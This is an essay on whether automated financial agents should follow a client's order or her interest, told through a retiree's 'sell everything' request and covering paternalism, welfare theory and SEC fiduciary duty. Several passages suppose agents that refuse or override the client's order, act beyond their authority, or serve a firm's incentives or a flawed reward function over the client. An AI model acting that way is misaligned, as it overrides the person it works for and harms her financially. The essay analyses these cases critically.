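# Best interest or stated instruction: whose standard should automated agents follow when they manage people's money?

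## What is the conflict between an instruction and an interest?

Automated financial agents are computer systems that advise people about their money or manage it for them. Some follow fixed rules and buy much the same funds for everyone who gives similar answers to a questionnaire. Newer ones run on language models and take orders in plain English. Both kinds will sometimes get an order that looks bad for the person giving it. The agent can then follow the order or apply some standard of what would serve that person well.

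Suppose a client named Ana is 61 and plans to retire at 65. Her account held $400,000, with 60% in shares and the rest in bonds and cash. Shares then fell by 25%, which reduced her shares from $240,000 to $180,000 and her account to $340,000. Ana opens the app of her automated manager and types "sell everything".

Left alone, the manager would do nearly the opposite and buy another $24,000 of shares, because they now make up about 53% of the account and it is set to keep her at 60%. Nobody can calculate on the day who is right. If shares climb back to their old level before Ana turns 65, selling will have cost her $60,000, less whatever interest the cash earned. If they fall by another quarter and stay there, selling will have saved her $45,000.

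### Who acts for whom

Ana is the principal, the person an agent acts for. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes an agent in the ordinary sense as someone with authority to act on behalf of a person or organization. Ana's stated instruction is what she tells the agent to do, whether in today's message, her settings or her questionnaire answers. Her objectives are the ends she wants the money to serve, such as retiring at 65. Her best interest is what would serve her well, and people disagree about how far that can differ from what she says she wants.

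Some agents are also fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act in another's best interest. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, draws the usual American contrast between investment advisers, who typically have authority to make investment decisions for their clients, and brokers, who generally only carry out transactions. In a discretionary account, the manager may trade without asking each time, while in a non-discretionary account the manager proposes trades and the client approves them. An execution-only service gives no advice, so if Ana held her shares through one, it would normally just sell them.

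A robo-adviser uses an algorithm to turn questionnaire answers into a portfolio, which it usually then manages. According to the entry *robo adviser* on the investor-education site of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the questionnaire typically covers financial goals, investment horizon, income and other assets, and risk tolerance. Many, but not all, robo-advisers have discretion over the account. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, built one of each kind for an experiment. The first only recommended a portfolio, while the second carried out its recommendation unless the investor overruled it. The investor made the final decision in both cases, but had to act to stop the second.

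Lambrecht and colleagues, citing the data company Statista, put the assets that robo-advisers manage at close to $2 trillion in 2025. Morningstar (2025) uses a narrower count, estimating that digital advice in the United States held $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, roughly 2% of the country's $36.8 trillion retail market. The estimates differ partly because they cover different regions and partly because it is unclear which services to include, since only one of the 16 American services that Morningstar reviewed still offered no human advice. All of these figures are far above the nearly $45 billion that the business held in early 2016.

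An AI agent runs on a language model, takes instructions in plain English and can carry out actions such as trades. A traditional robo-adviser's client mostly communicates through a form, whereas Ana can tell an AI agent anything she likes, including things a form's designers did not anticipate. Such agents are no longer only for specialists. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerage Robinhood opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026.

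### Seven causes of one order

Ana's message does not explain her instruction. At least seven different situations could have led her to send it, and in several of them the instruction does not conflict with her interest.

| Cause | What happened | Do instruction and interest conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Ana meant to sell one fund and left out its name. | Her words conflict with her interest. What she meant does not. |
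| A false belief | She has read that the company running her funds is failing, and the report is untrue. | Yes, but she would withdraw the order if she knew the facts. |
| Fear | She knows the facts and cannot bear to watch another fall. | Probably, if she still wants to retire at 65 and the plan suited her. |
| A need for cash | She is buying her sister's half of a house and needs $300,000 this week. | Hardly. The manager's information is out of date. |
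| Different values | She prefers a smaller sum that holds steady to a larger one that might not. The manager assumed otherwise. | No. The manager had her wrong from the start. |
| Coaching by a fraudster | A caller posing as her bank told her to sell and move the money to a "safe account". | Yes, severely. The purpose behind the order is the caller's. |
| A change from an earlier plan | In a calm year she wrote: "If shares fall, keep me invested." | Her two instructions conflict with each other. Which one fits her interest is open. |

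The slip is the easiest to deal with, because one question ("the whole account?") will usually expose it. A false belief is harder to correct, because the agent has to have the right facts and Ana has to believe them. The agent can also easily mistake a forecast for a false belief. Suppose Ana is selling because she expects shares to drop further. She may have poor grounds for that forecast, but nobody can show her at the time that it is wrong. An agent that treated every gloomy forecast as a factual error would be replacing her forecast with its own.

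With the house purchase, the agent's judgment depends on what it can see. According to an IMF technical note on AI in securities markets, some robo-advisers gather information only through questionnaires, while others let clients share details of their other accounts and investments. An agent with access to those details might have spotted a deposit paid to the seller's lawyer, while one with only a four-year-old questionnaire would see a client abandoning her plan after a fall in the market. The amount matters too. If Ana needed $30,000 and sold $340,000, the need for cash would explain only a small part of the order.

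There is evidence to support the worry that the agent might have the wrong picture of Ana's values. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 7,141 users of a leading Chinese robo-adviser. Everyone answered the same 11-question risk survey, but half saw the answer options in the original order and half saw them reversed, with the riskiest first. On one question, the original order ran from a 4% return with no loss to a 30% return with a possible 40% loss.

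Reversing the order raised the average risk score by 3.35 points on a scale from 18 to 89. It put 57% of users in the highest risk category, compared with 48% under the original order, and 2.2% in the lowest, compared with 4.5%. The platform bars users in the lowest category from investing in shares. These shifts are modest, and most people would probably have ended up in the same category either way, but the manager cannot tell which clients were affected. In a separate survey of about 3,000 affluent and experienced American investors, Yan and colleagues found that order affected answers about preferences, goals and expectations, which are meant to capture what a client wants, but not answers about age or gender.

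Ana may not have deliberately chosen to hold 60% in shares. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) reviews research on robo-advisers in which people who had previously held only shares stayed at a platform's default of 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. If Ana also accepted a default, "sell everything" might be her first considered statement to the manager about risk.

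Fear is hard to tell apart from different values, since either could lead Ana to send the same message when the market falls. One rough test is whether she would have said the same in a calm month. It also helps to distinguish risk tolerance, how much loss a person can bear emotionally, from risk capacity, how much she can afford to lose given her wealth and the date she needs the money. With four years to go and other savings, Ana might have the capacity to wait out a fall but not the tolerance. Her fear would then be evidence that the portfolio may be wrong for her, even if it looks good on paper, because she cannot hold it through a fall. Selling some of it could be sensible even if selling all of it is not.

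Fraud often works through two of the other causes, as when the caller frightens Ana and tells her something false. Unlike them, it involves someone who is trying to take the money. Its timing also differs, because the $340,000 is still in Ana's name after the sale, and she loses it, perhaps for good, only when it is transferred. Regulators treat this danger as routine. FINRA's (2025) annual oversight report has one section on cyber-enabled fraud and another on older investors and trusted contact persons, whom a firm may call if it suspects something is wrong.

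The calm-year letter raises a different difficulty, because no fact is missing and no outsider is involved. The letter is a standing mandate, an instruction given in advance to bind how the agent acts later, and Ana wrote it for this kind of day. She had full authority to give both the mandate and her latest instruction, so the agent can't choose between them by doing what the client says. Always following the latest instruction would make the mandate useless when it is needed, but always following the earlier one would stop Ana from acting on anything she has learned since, such as a diagnosis that makes her want to stop work at 62.

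### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the manager sells the shares in Ana's account and share prices recover within the year. Ana might complain that the manager misunderstood her, that it obeyed an order it should have questioned, or that it was serving someone else's interests. The account statement would look the same in all three cases.

Misreading an instruction means failing to understand what the principal meant. Ana's "everything" might mean only her shares, which had just fallen, or also her $160,000 of bonds and cash, which had not. A human adviser of ten years would probably guess which she meant. Ruppert notes that AI agents lack this tacit knowledge, and lists as a risk that they may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". A misreading is still a mistake even if the trade turns out well, because Ana did not ask for that trade.

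Harmful obedience involves no misunderstanding. The manager understood exactly what Ana meant by "sell everything" and sold at a fair price, but the sale left her worse placed to retire at 65. The complaint must be that the manager should have asked, warned, waited or refused. Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on what the manager had agreed to do, because a firm that Ana pays for advice has promised more than an execution-only service, which promises to carry out orders.

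The remaining failure is disloyalty, in which the agent serves someone else's interest while appearing to serve the principal's. It arises from a conflict of interest, an incentive that might incline an adviser, or its software, to favour someone other than the client. The problem persists in software because a firm can build its incentives into the algorithm. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) describes portfolios that favour funds issued by the institution that runs the advice service, which earns management fees on them. Gamba and colleagues add the example of cash sweep programmes, which deposit clients' uninvested money at below-market interest rates and bring the platform revenue.

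Either response to Ana's instruction could be disloyal. If the firm earns money on idle cash, it profits from a prompt sale, which would look like respect for her wishes. If it charges a percentage of the assets it manages, it has a reason to talk her out of selling and taking her money elsewhere, and the delay would look like concern about her retirement. Her account is worth $850 a year to the firm at 0.25%, the median annual fee that Morningstar found among American robo-advisers. A manager with nothing to gain might make the same sale or the same refusal, so whether the manager obeyed Ana is weak evidence of whom it was serving.

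AI agents add a kind of conflict that may benefit no one. Ruppert warns that a poorly designed reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise, could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. For example, an agent trained to keep customers active might readily accept Ana's order simply because it is a trade. Even if the firm neither intended this nor profited from it, the agent would still be working towards something other than Ana's objectives.

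## What counts as a person's interest, and who decides?

Even when an agent has no conflicts of interest, it can be unclear what it should do with Ana's order, because it is meant to serve her best interest and philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* divides their theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Ana's case requires a further division within desire theories, because it matters a great deal whether the agent should go by what she wants or by what she would want if she knew more.

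### Four accounts of Ana's interest

On the simplest desire theory, Ana is better off to the extent that she gets what she now wants. She wants to sell, so the agent should sell. Economists came to favour such theories partly because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure and pain are hard to measure. But some desires are not worth having. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user crave it every morning. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day, so if well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, his life is going well. By the same reasoning, a trading app that gave Ana a fresh urge to trade each morning and let her act on it would be doing her good. A common revision of the theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Ana's wish to retire at 65 is one of these, so it counts against selling if selling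 puts that retirement at risk.

On an informed-preference theory, Ana's interests depend on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The encyclopedia's example is a young monk who turns down work outside the monastery, as a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what either life is like. Ana is in a similar position if she has only ever held the portfolio her robo-adviser started her on. The false report about her fund company is easy to deal with under this theory, but her fear is harder. The relevant facts include both how earlier market falls ended and how badly she will sleep over the next four years, and nobody can be sure which would matter more to her.

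On a desire theory, getting something benefits a person only if she actually wants it. An agent that keeps Ana in shares because she would want them if she were better informed does not yet satisfy any desire of hers to hold them. If the agent explained the facts to her, she might come to want the shares.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both mainly by their intensity and duration. On this view, the agent would have to weigh four years of dread against a leaner retirement. If selling cost Ana $60,000, she would lose $200 a month over a 25-year retirement, and some people would gladly pay that to stop fearing the news. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked without her knowing that they weren't real. Most people say they would refuse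 to use it. An app that showed Ana a steady but false balance would be similar, because it would make her feel better only until she tried to spend the money.

Finally, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, may be good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Money would not normally be on a list of such things, because it is good only for what it buys, so the agent would have to find out what Ana's money is for. Some philosophers add autonomy, which means running one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, Ana's choice to sell has some value in itself. Critics call these theories elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, which holds that something on the list benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it.

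| Account | Ana is afraid | Ana believes a false report | Ana prefers a smaller, steadier sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Sell. | Sell. | Sell. |
| Informed preferences | Explain the likely effects, then see what she wants. | Correct the report, and hold if she changes her mind. | Sell, or move her to a safer mix. |
| Felt wellbeing | Sell if the dread outweighs the later loss of comfort. | Reassure her, and sell if the worry persists. | Sell if a steady balance keeps her calm. |
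| Objective list | Hold if the goods on the list depend on growth. | Hold, for the same reason. | Depends on what the smaller sum would deprive her of. |

Choosing a row would not settle what the agent may do. As the encyclopedia's entry points out, someone could hold a very elitist theory of what is good for people and also believe that nobody may interfere with what people choose.

### When may anyone interfere?

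John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce her. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, so interference tends to backfire. Dworkin thinks this can establish only a presumption, and an agent that knew Ana's interests better than she did could rebut it. The second argument gives free choice a value of its own. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", so better forecasting software doesn't weaken this argument.

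The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* illustrates the main division, between soft and hard paternalism, with Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. Suppose nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go on if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism lets others supply information or point out faulty reasoning when a choice is not fully voluntary, but requires them to respect a voluntary choice that follows.

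If Ana is selling because of the false report, a soft paternalist agent would tell her the report is false, then sell if she still wanted to. Her fear is harder to judge, because Feinberg's distinction depends on how much fear makes a choice involuntary. If any strong feeling is enough, an agent could block almost every sale in a falling market and still count as a soft paternalist. A more defensible test is whether Ana can understand what the agent tells her. If she can describe what she might be giving up and still wants to sell, her choice is voluntary even though she is frightened.

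Philosophers also distinguish interference with means from interference with ends. A "weak" paternalist would make a man wear a seat belt if the man prefers safety to convenience, while a "strong" one would do so even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety. Ana's agent might be protecting her own end, retirement at 65, from a bad choice of means, but showing this would require knowing that selling defeats that end. Selling could equally save her $45,000. The evidence that seat belts protect people is much stronger than the evidence for any four-year forecast of share prices.

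In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe draws a related distinction between judging a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook and judging her mistaken by one outside it. An agent that relied on an objective list Ana did not accept would be using an external standard, and would have more to justify than one that relied on her informed preferences, which are an internal standard.

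### Better off by her own judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended a milder form of influence in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or greatly changing the financial incentives, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has picked. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism, but only about how people reach their goals.

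The test works best when the person had a preference before the nudge. Sunstein's Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan but has not got round to it, so automatic enrolment gives her what she already wanted. Joan, a student, drinks more than she would like. Sunstein describes people like her as both a planner with longer-term aims and a doer who gives way in the moment, and a nudge strengthens the planner. Mary likes the cheap health plan with limited cover that she is given by default, but she would have liked the expensive plan if she had started there, so both defaults pass the test. To choose between them, Sunstein would look directly at Mary's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

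Ana is like Edna if her order is based on the false report, and like Joan if she knows that she panics and wishes she didn't. Her 60% in shares may be more like Mary's health plan. If she would have been just as content with 50%, the agent cannot use her own judgement to decide which figure to maintain.

Sugden, an economist who has debated the test with Sunstein, thinks it has a more basic problem. Suppose a doctor emphasises the benefits of an operation and the patient agrees to it. The patient then reads a website that emphasises the risks, and wishes he had refused. His judgement depends on the framing, so the doctor cannot use it to decide which framing to choose. Ana might likewise want to sell after seeing a chart of the past month, but stay invested after seeing one of the past thirty years. The agent has to show her something, and her decision may depend on which chart it picks.

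Sunstein's *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) extends the argument to AI, describing "choice engines" that would help consumers overcome missing information and biases. The aim is to reduce "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as a poorer old age for Ana. Sunstein wants a high degree of personalisation and freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also warns that self-interested firms could use the same tools to exploit people's weaknesses. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity.

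The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of that paper, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. It says Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice because the chooser knows best, and argues that AI removes this justification by identifying her biases, and even predicting what she will want next year, better than she can. Ana could then keep the formal right to refuse any suggestion but gradually stop using it. Pope, who defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, counts the developmental value of choice among the four strongest objections to it. An investor who accepts good suggestions for twenty years may end up richer but have little practice at recognizing bad ones.

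### The argument for overriding

An agent that refuses to sell needs a stronger argument than one that shows Ana a chart. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People make predictable mistakes with money.
2. The agent can tell that this order is one of them.
3. It knows what the person would have chosen without the mistake.
4. Acting on that choice leaves her better off.

Behavioural research gives considerable support to the claim that people make predictable mistakes. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes coercive paternalists who think such findings greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans. But an inconsistency between choices does not show which one was wrong. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students were given a coffee mug they could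 sell, while others chose between a mug and money. The sellers' median valuation was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. It is hard to defend both figures at once, but the experiment does not show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little. Infante and colleagues do accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for energy has made a mistake when competing suppliers offer exactly the same product.

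If Ana bought the more expensive of two identical funds, the agent could be confident that she had made that kind of mistake. Selling after prices fall is more like the coffee mug example.

Detecting the mistake in a particular order is harder than knowing that many people make it. Suppose 100 clients send Ana's message after a fall, 60 of them in a panic they will regret and 40 for reasons they would stand by. An agent that classified 80% of each group correctly would stop 48 panicked sales and let 12 through. It would also stop 8 sales it should have carried out, so one in seven of the clients it stopped would have a fair complaint. Those clients would lose only a minute if the agent stopped sales to ask a question, but one of them may lose a house if it refused to sell.

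### What would Ana have chosen otherwise?

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare without guessing at anyone's hidden desires. They describe a choice situation as a pair, (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is the set of conditions that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator would treat as irrelevant, such as the default, the wording or the time of choosing. Option *x* beats *y*, written *x P\* y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever *d* is.

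Suppose Ana can stay invested, sell everything, or sell everything through a broker that charges an extra 2%. She never picks the more expensive sale when the ordinary one is available, so the ordinary sale ranks above it. Staying and selling are unranked because she stays in calm months and sells after a fall. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation has no cycles, so an agent following it could not lead Ana through a series of "improvements" back to where she began. If she would choose an option from a set, the relation also never ranks another option in that set above it. But it gives the agent no answer where her choices conflict.

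To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices made in suspect situations, where there is evidence that the person misperceived her options, perhaps because she overlooked some or wrongly forecast their consequences. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in sound situations. The evidence of error may come from neuroscience, but a simple test of what she knew can also be enough.

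The false report fits this criterion well because it made Ana think she had to sell or lose everything. The agent can set that order aside and follow what she chooses when she has the facts. To set aside an order she gave in fear, the agent would need evidence that fear had distorted her view of the options. If she can correctly describe the fall, the possible cost of selling and the date she needs the money, her order still counts, and the criterion again gives no ranking.

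Infante and colleagues object to the wider project of working out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The improved Joe knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, but there may be no calculation that combines the two into a single ranking. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front.

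A flawless Ana who knew the entire history of the stock market would still have to decide how much risk of a poorer old age to accept for a chance of a richer one. She might reasonably choose to hold 50% in shares one day and 60% on another.

Defenders of the project have replied in several ways. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is roughly a matter of whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. It argues that structural rationality can explain purified preferences without an inner agent. An automated agent could then tell Ana that her order fits badly with her plan to retire at 65. But she could restore the fit by dropping either one, so the agent would still not know which she would keep. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences, arguing that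 people construct their preferences when they face a choice. It defends another standard for judging that people choose badly.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, but denies that wellbeing consists in satisfying them. On his view, an agent could give less weight to a panicking client's order without claiming to have found her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden also criticised Hausman, but their rejoinder, *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attacked. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limits in his alternative, which judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people. By Sugden's standard, Ana's ability to sell when she likes would matter whether or not she used it well.

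The objection is weak when Ana has made a careless mistake, believed a false report or bought the more expensive of two identical funds. It is much stronger when the agent relies on a judgment about how much risk she should take, as it usually does when it refuses to sell.

### Would the override leave her better off?

Suppose the agent has guessed Ana's preference correctly. If her good consists of things like income and health, whether the override helped her is a question of fact. If it includes making her own decisions, the override has harmed her in some way even when the shares recover. Thoma (2020) describes another reason to defer to people's preferences, humility about the interests of others, and notes that this humility is harder to act on when people's choices are inconsistent.

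The four premises also don't establish the conclusion, because a benefit to Ana does not automatically give the agent permission to impose it. Arneson (1998) summarises the opposing view in *Paternalism* that if one can stop people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism calls it implausible that a benefit always justifies imposing it, because that ignores the difference between helping someone with her consent and forcing help on her. Ana can provide some of the missing permission by consenting in advance.

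### Which Ana speaks for her?

Suppose the letter Ana wrote in a calm year had said, more bluntly, "Do not let me sell in a panic." Writers on the subject call a standing mandate like this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. An agent that holds Ana to her letter may not be acting paternalistically, since the encyclopedia's definition of paternalism requires interference without consent.

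The case for following the earlier Ana is that she was thinking about her whole retirement and was not watching her balance fall. Bernheim and Rangel report the argument that choices made at a distance are a better guide because they do not set off the processes behind lapses of self-control. Her letter also protects her from a weakness that she knows about but the agent can only guess at.

The later Ana can reply that only she knows what losing $60,000 feels like. Bernheim and Rangel also give her side, suggesting that people may properly appreciate an experience only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that even a choice made in advance can depend on the person's state when making it. Workers picked a snack for delivery a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier,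 were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even with the delivery time held constant. A rising market may similarly have shaped Ana's letter by making a 25% loss hard to imagine.

Asking Ana in advance which of her choices should count does not resolve this. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to answer before the moment arrives, so her answer is also a choice made at a distance. It cannot show that such choices deserve priority. Treating her answer as decisive would need a further justification, and asking her to choose whether it should be decisive would raise the same problem again.

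Mill would not have enforced every such commitment. He opposed letting people contract themselves into slavery, because that one free choice would destroy their freedom. A letter that delays a sale by a week barely limits Ana's later choices. One that locks her account until she is 65 limits them severely, because she couldn't use the money if, for example, she fell ill or wanted to buy her sister's half of the house.

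There is some evidence that people want limited commitments of this kind. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden considers this question a very low bar and suggests looking at whether people use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" with which online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report that Sugden cites, customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This shows real demand for the tool, but not that most customers want it.

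The gamblers' lock also works without anyone diagnosing the gambler. Ana's letter forbids a sale "in a panic", so the agent must first decide whether she is panicking, and she will probably deny it. She would have done better to write, "If I ask to sell everything after a fall of more than 20%, wait five working days and ask me again." The agent could follow that without judging her state of mind, and she could still sell after the wait. The agent would then have good reason to follow her earlier instruction, provided she knew when she wrote it how much waiting could cost her. If shares fell another 5% during the wait, for example, it would cost her $9,000.

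## What does fiduciary duty require when a client's instruction looks unwise?

If Ana's manager is an investment adviser in the United States, it is a fiduciary, and its duty starts from her goals for her money. It can decide how to treat her order without a theory of wellbeing. The fullest official account of that duty is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which covers both human advisers and robo-advisers. SEC staff issued separate guidance for robo-advisers in 2017.

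According to the SEC, an adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". Under the duty of care, the adviser must learn the client's objectives and give competent advice that serves them. It must also seek good terms when it chooses the broker for a trade, and monitor the account as often as the relationship calls for. Under the duty of loyalty, it may not place its own interest above the client's, and it must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser can break the law through carelessness, because one of the antifraud provisions behind these duties does not require the SEC to prove bad intent.

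The SEC uses "best interest" more narrowly than philosophers do. An adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest, based on the client's own objectives. In effect, the adviser uses its expertise to pursue goals the client has chosen. If Ana wants to retire at 65, her manager cannot plan for her to work until 70 because it thinks work is good for people. But if it believes that selling all her shares is a poor way to retire at 65, it should tell her so.

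### Is "sell everything" an end or a means?

Suppose Ana still wants to retire at 65 and thinks selling will protect her plan. Her order is then a means to that goal, and the manager can check whether it would work. If she needs $380,000 at 65, her $340,000 would grow to about $383,000 in cash earning 3% a year, so she could reach her goal without owning any shares. At 2%, she would be about $12,000 short. The manager can show her both figures, along with what might happen if she stays invested.

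Suppose instead that she no longer wants to own anything that can lose a quarter of its value. That is an objective, and a manager that kept defending 60% in shares would be pursuing a goal she had given up. She may also want both a steady balance and a full retirement at 65, but be unable to have both. The SEC's standard does not rank these goals for her. She has to decide, though an adviser can show her how much of one she would have to give up for the other.

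Under the fiduciary standard, the SEC expects advisers to consider whether they are recommending investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks". This covers both risk capacity and risk tolerance, so a manager cannot answer a frightened client just by showing that she can afford the loss.

### What the adviser has to find out

An adviser can serve a client's objectives only if it knows them. For an ordinary investor, the SEC requires at least a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. An adviser drawing up a comprehensive plan would generally also need to know about the client's debts, tax position, marital status and insurance.

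This information goes out of date. In its 2018 proposal, the SEC wrote that an adviser "must" update a client's profile, but it softened this in the final version to say that updating will generally be necessary. How often depends on the circumstances, including whether the adviser knows of an event, such as a retirement or a divorce, that may have made the profile wrong. Ana's message is arguably such an event. According to her profile, she can hold her investments through a market fall, but she has just asked to sell during one, so either the profile is wrong or something has happened to her. If the manager asks her which, she will probably mention her sister's house.

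An adviser that has made a reasonable inquiry can generally rely on what the client tells it about her financial circumstances. If Ana invented $200,000 of savings, nobody should later fault the manager's advice for relying on that figure. She knows her income and savings, but her answers about risk are less reliable, as the Chinese questionnaire trial showed.

An adviser's duties also depend on what it agreed to do. The SEC says that an adviser that charges an ongoing fee based on account size has relatively extensive duties to advise and monitor. One that sells a single financial plan for a single fee is unlikely to have any duty to monitor, unless the contract says otherwise. A firm that manages only a large institution's bonds needs to understand the client's aims for those bonds, but not for the rest of its portfolio. Ana pays her manager 0.25% a year to look after everything in the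 account, so it could hardly argue that a 25% fall in her shares was outside its responsibility.

### The same investment for different clients

The SEC gives several examples of how objectives change the advice.

| Investment | When it may be wrong for a cautious retail client | When it may be right |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate | As a bet on which way a price will move. | For the same client, as protection against interest-rate or other risks in her portfolio. |
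| Shares bought on margin, meaning with borrowed money | Even where the same shares bought without a loan would suit her. | For a financially sophisticated client with the appropriate risk tolerance. |
| Leveraged and inverse funds, which multiply or reverse the market's daily moves | Where she has no specific, short-term trading aim. | Where she has such an aim, and the adviser monitors the fund daily. |
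| Penny stocks and other thinly traded shares | Where they fall outside her objectives and risk tolerance. | Where they pass the closer scrutiny that an adviser should generally give them. |

One reason for the caution is that borrowing magnifies losses. If Ana had borrowed $240,000 to double her holding of shares, the 25% fall would have cost her $120,000, half of the money she had put in herself. Less obviously, a leveraged fund can lose money even when the market ends where it started. Suppose a fund doubles the market's daily moves, and the market falls from 100 to 90 one day and returns to 100 the next. The fund loses 20% and then gains 22.2%, which leaves it at about 97.8. Over many such days, these losses can add up.

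The SEC also says that an adviser does not meet its duty by picking the lowest-cost option without considering anything else. An adviser also needs reasons for recommending a choice that looks cautious, such as moving to cash. Advice to sell everything could be sensible for a client who needs the money this week but careless for one who won't need it for thirty years.

These examples all concern what an adviser may recommend. The SEC sets no separate rule for a client who hears the advice and orders the opposite, so guidance on that case has to come from the law of agency. But whether the client should trust the adviser's warning depends first on the duty of loyalty.

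### Loyalty, disclosure and consent

The leading case involves Capital Gains Research Bureau, which sold a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. According to the student case summary *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc*, on six occasions in 1960 the firm bought a stock shortly before recommending it as a long-term investment. The price rose within days, and the firm sold.

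The SEC sought an injunction requiring the firm to tell its subscribers, but lost in the lower courts. According to Bronston's *Securities-Investment Advisers Act of 1940-Antifraud Provisions Interpreted*, the full appeals court ruled, with four judges dissenting, that advisers had no affirmative duty to reveal their own holdings. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), holding that the practice operated as a fraud or deceit on clients and that the SEC could obtain an order compelling disclosure. The Court found that Congress meant to "eliminate, or at least to expose" any conflict that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested.

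The subscribers were entitled to know that the firm stood to gain from their purchases, so the SEC did not have to prove that the shares were bad investments. *Capital Gains* is therefore strong authority for the duty of loyalty but gives little direct guidance on unwise instructions. The duty of care has had more doubters. When the SEC consulted on its interpretation, the law firm Dechert questioned whether the duty had enough legal support, although most commenters accepted it.

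Disclosure has to be specific. An adviser that already has a conflict cannot say only that it "may" have one, and the SEC has brought enforcement cases over that word. But the requirements for consent are fairly loose. A client can consent implicitly by opening an account, or keeping it open, after receiving the disclosures. The adviser need not check that each client understood them, but it cannot accept a client's consent if it knows, or should know, that the client did not understand.

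The SEC does not let an adviser rely on consent alone, which matters because implied consent may be weak evidence of what the client understood. Disclosure and consent stop the conflict itself from being a breach, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest. Ana accepted her manager's fee when she signed up, but that would not excuse the manager for urging her to stay invested to keep its $850 a year.

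Ana also cannot waive the whole duty. The SEC gives three examples of contract terms that would be inconsistent with the Advisers Act, even for sophisticated clients: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. The SEC's proposed interpretation went further, saying that an adviser could not "disclose or negotiate away" the duty at all. A committee of the American Bar Association objected that this cast doubt on whether advisers and clients could agree on what services the adviser would provide, and the SEC changed the wording. Ana can therefore hire an adviser to look only at her bonds, but the adviser would still owe her a duty of loyalty in that work.

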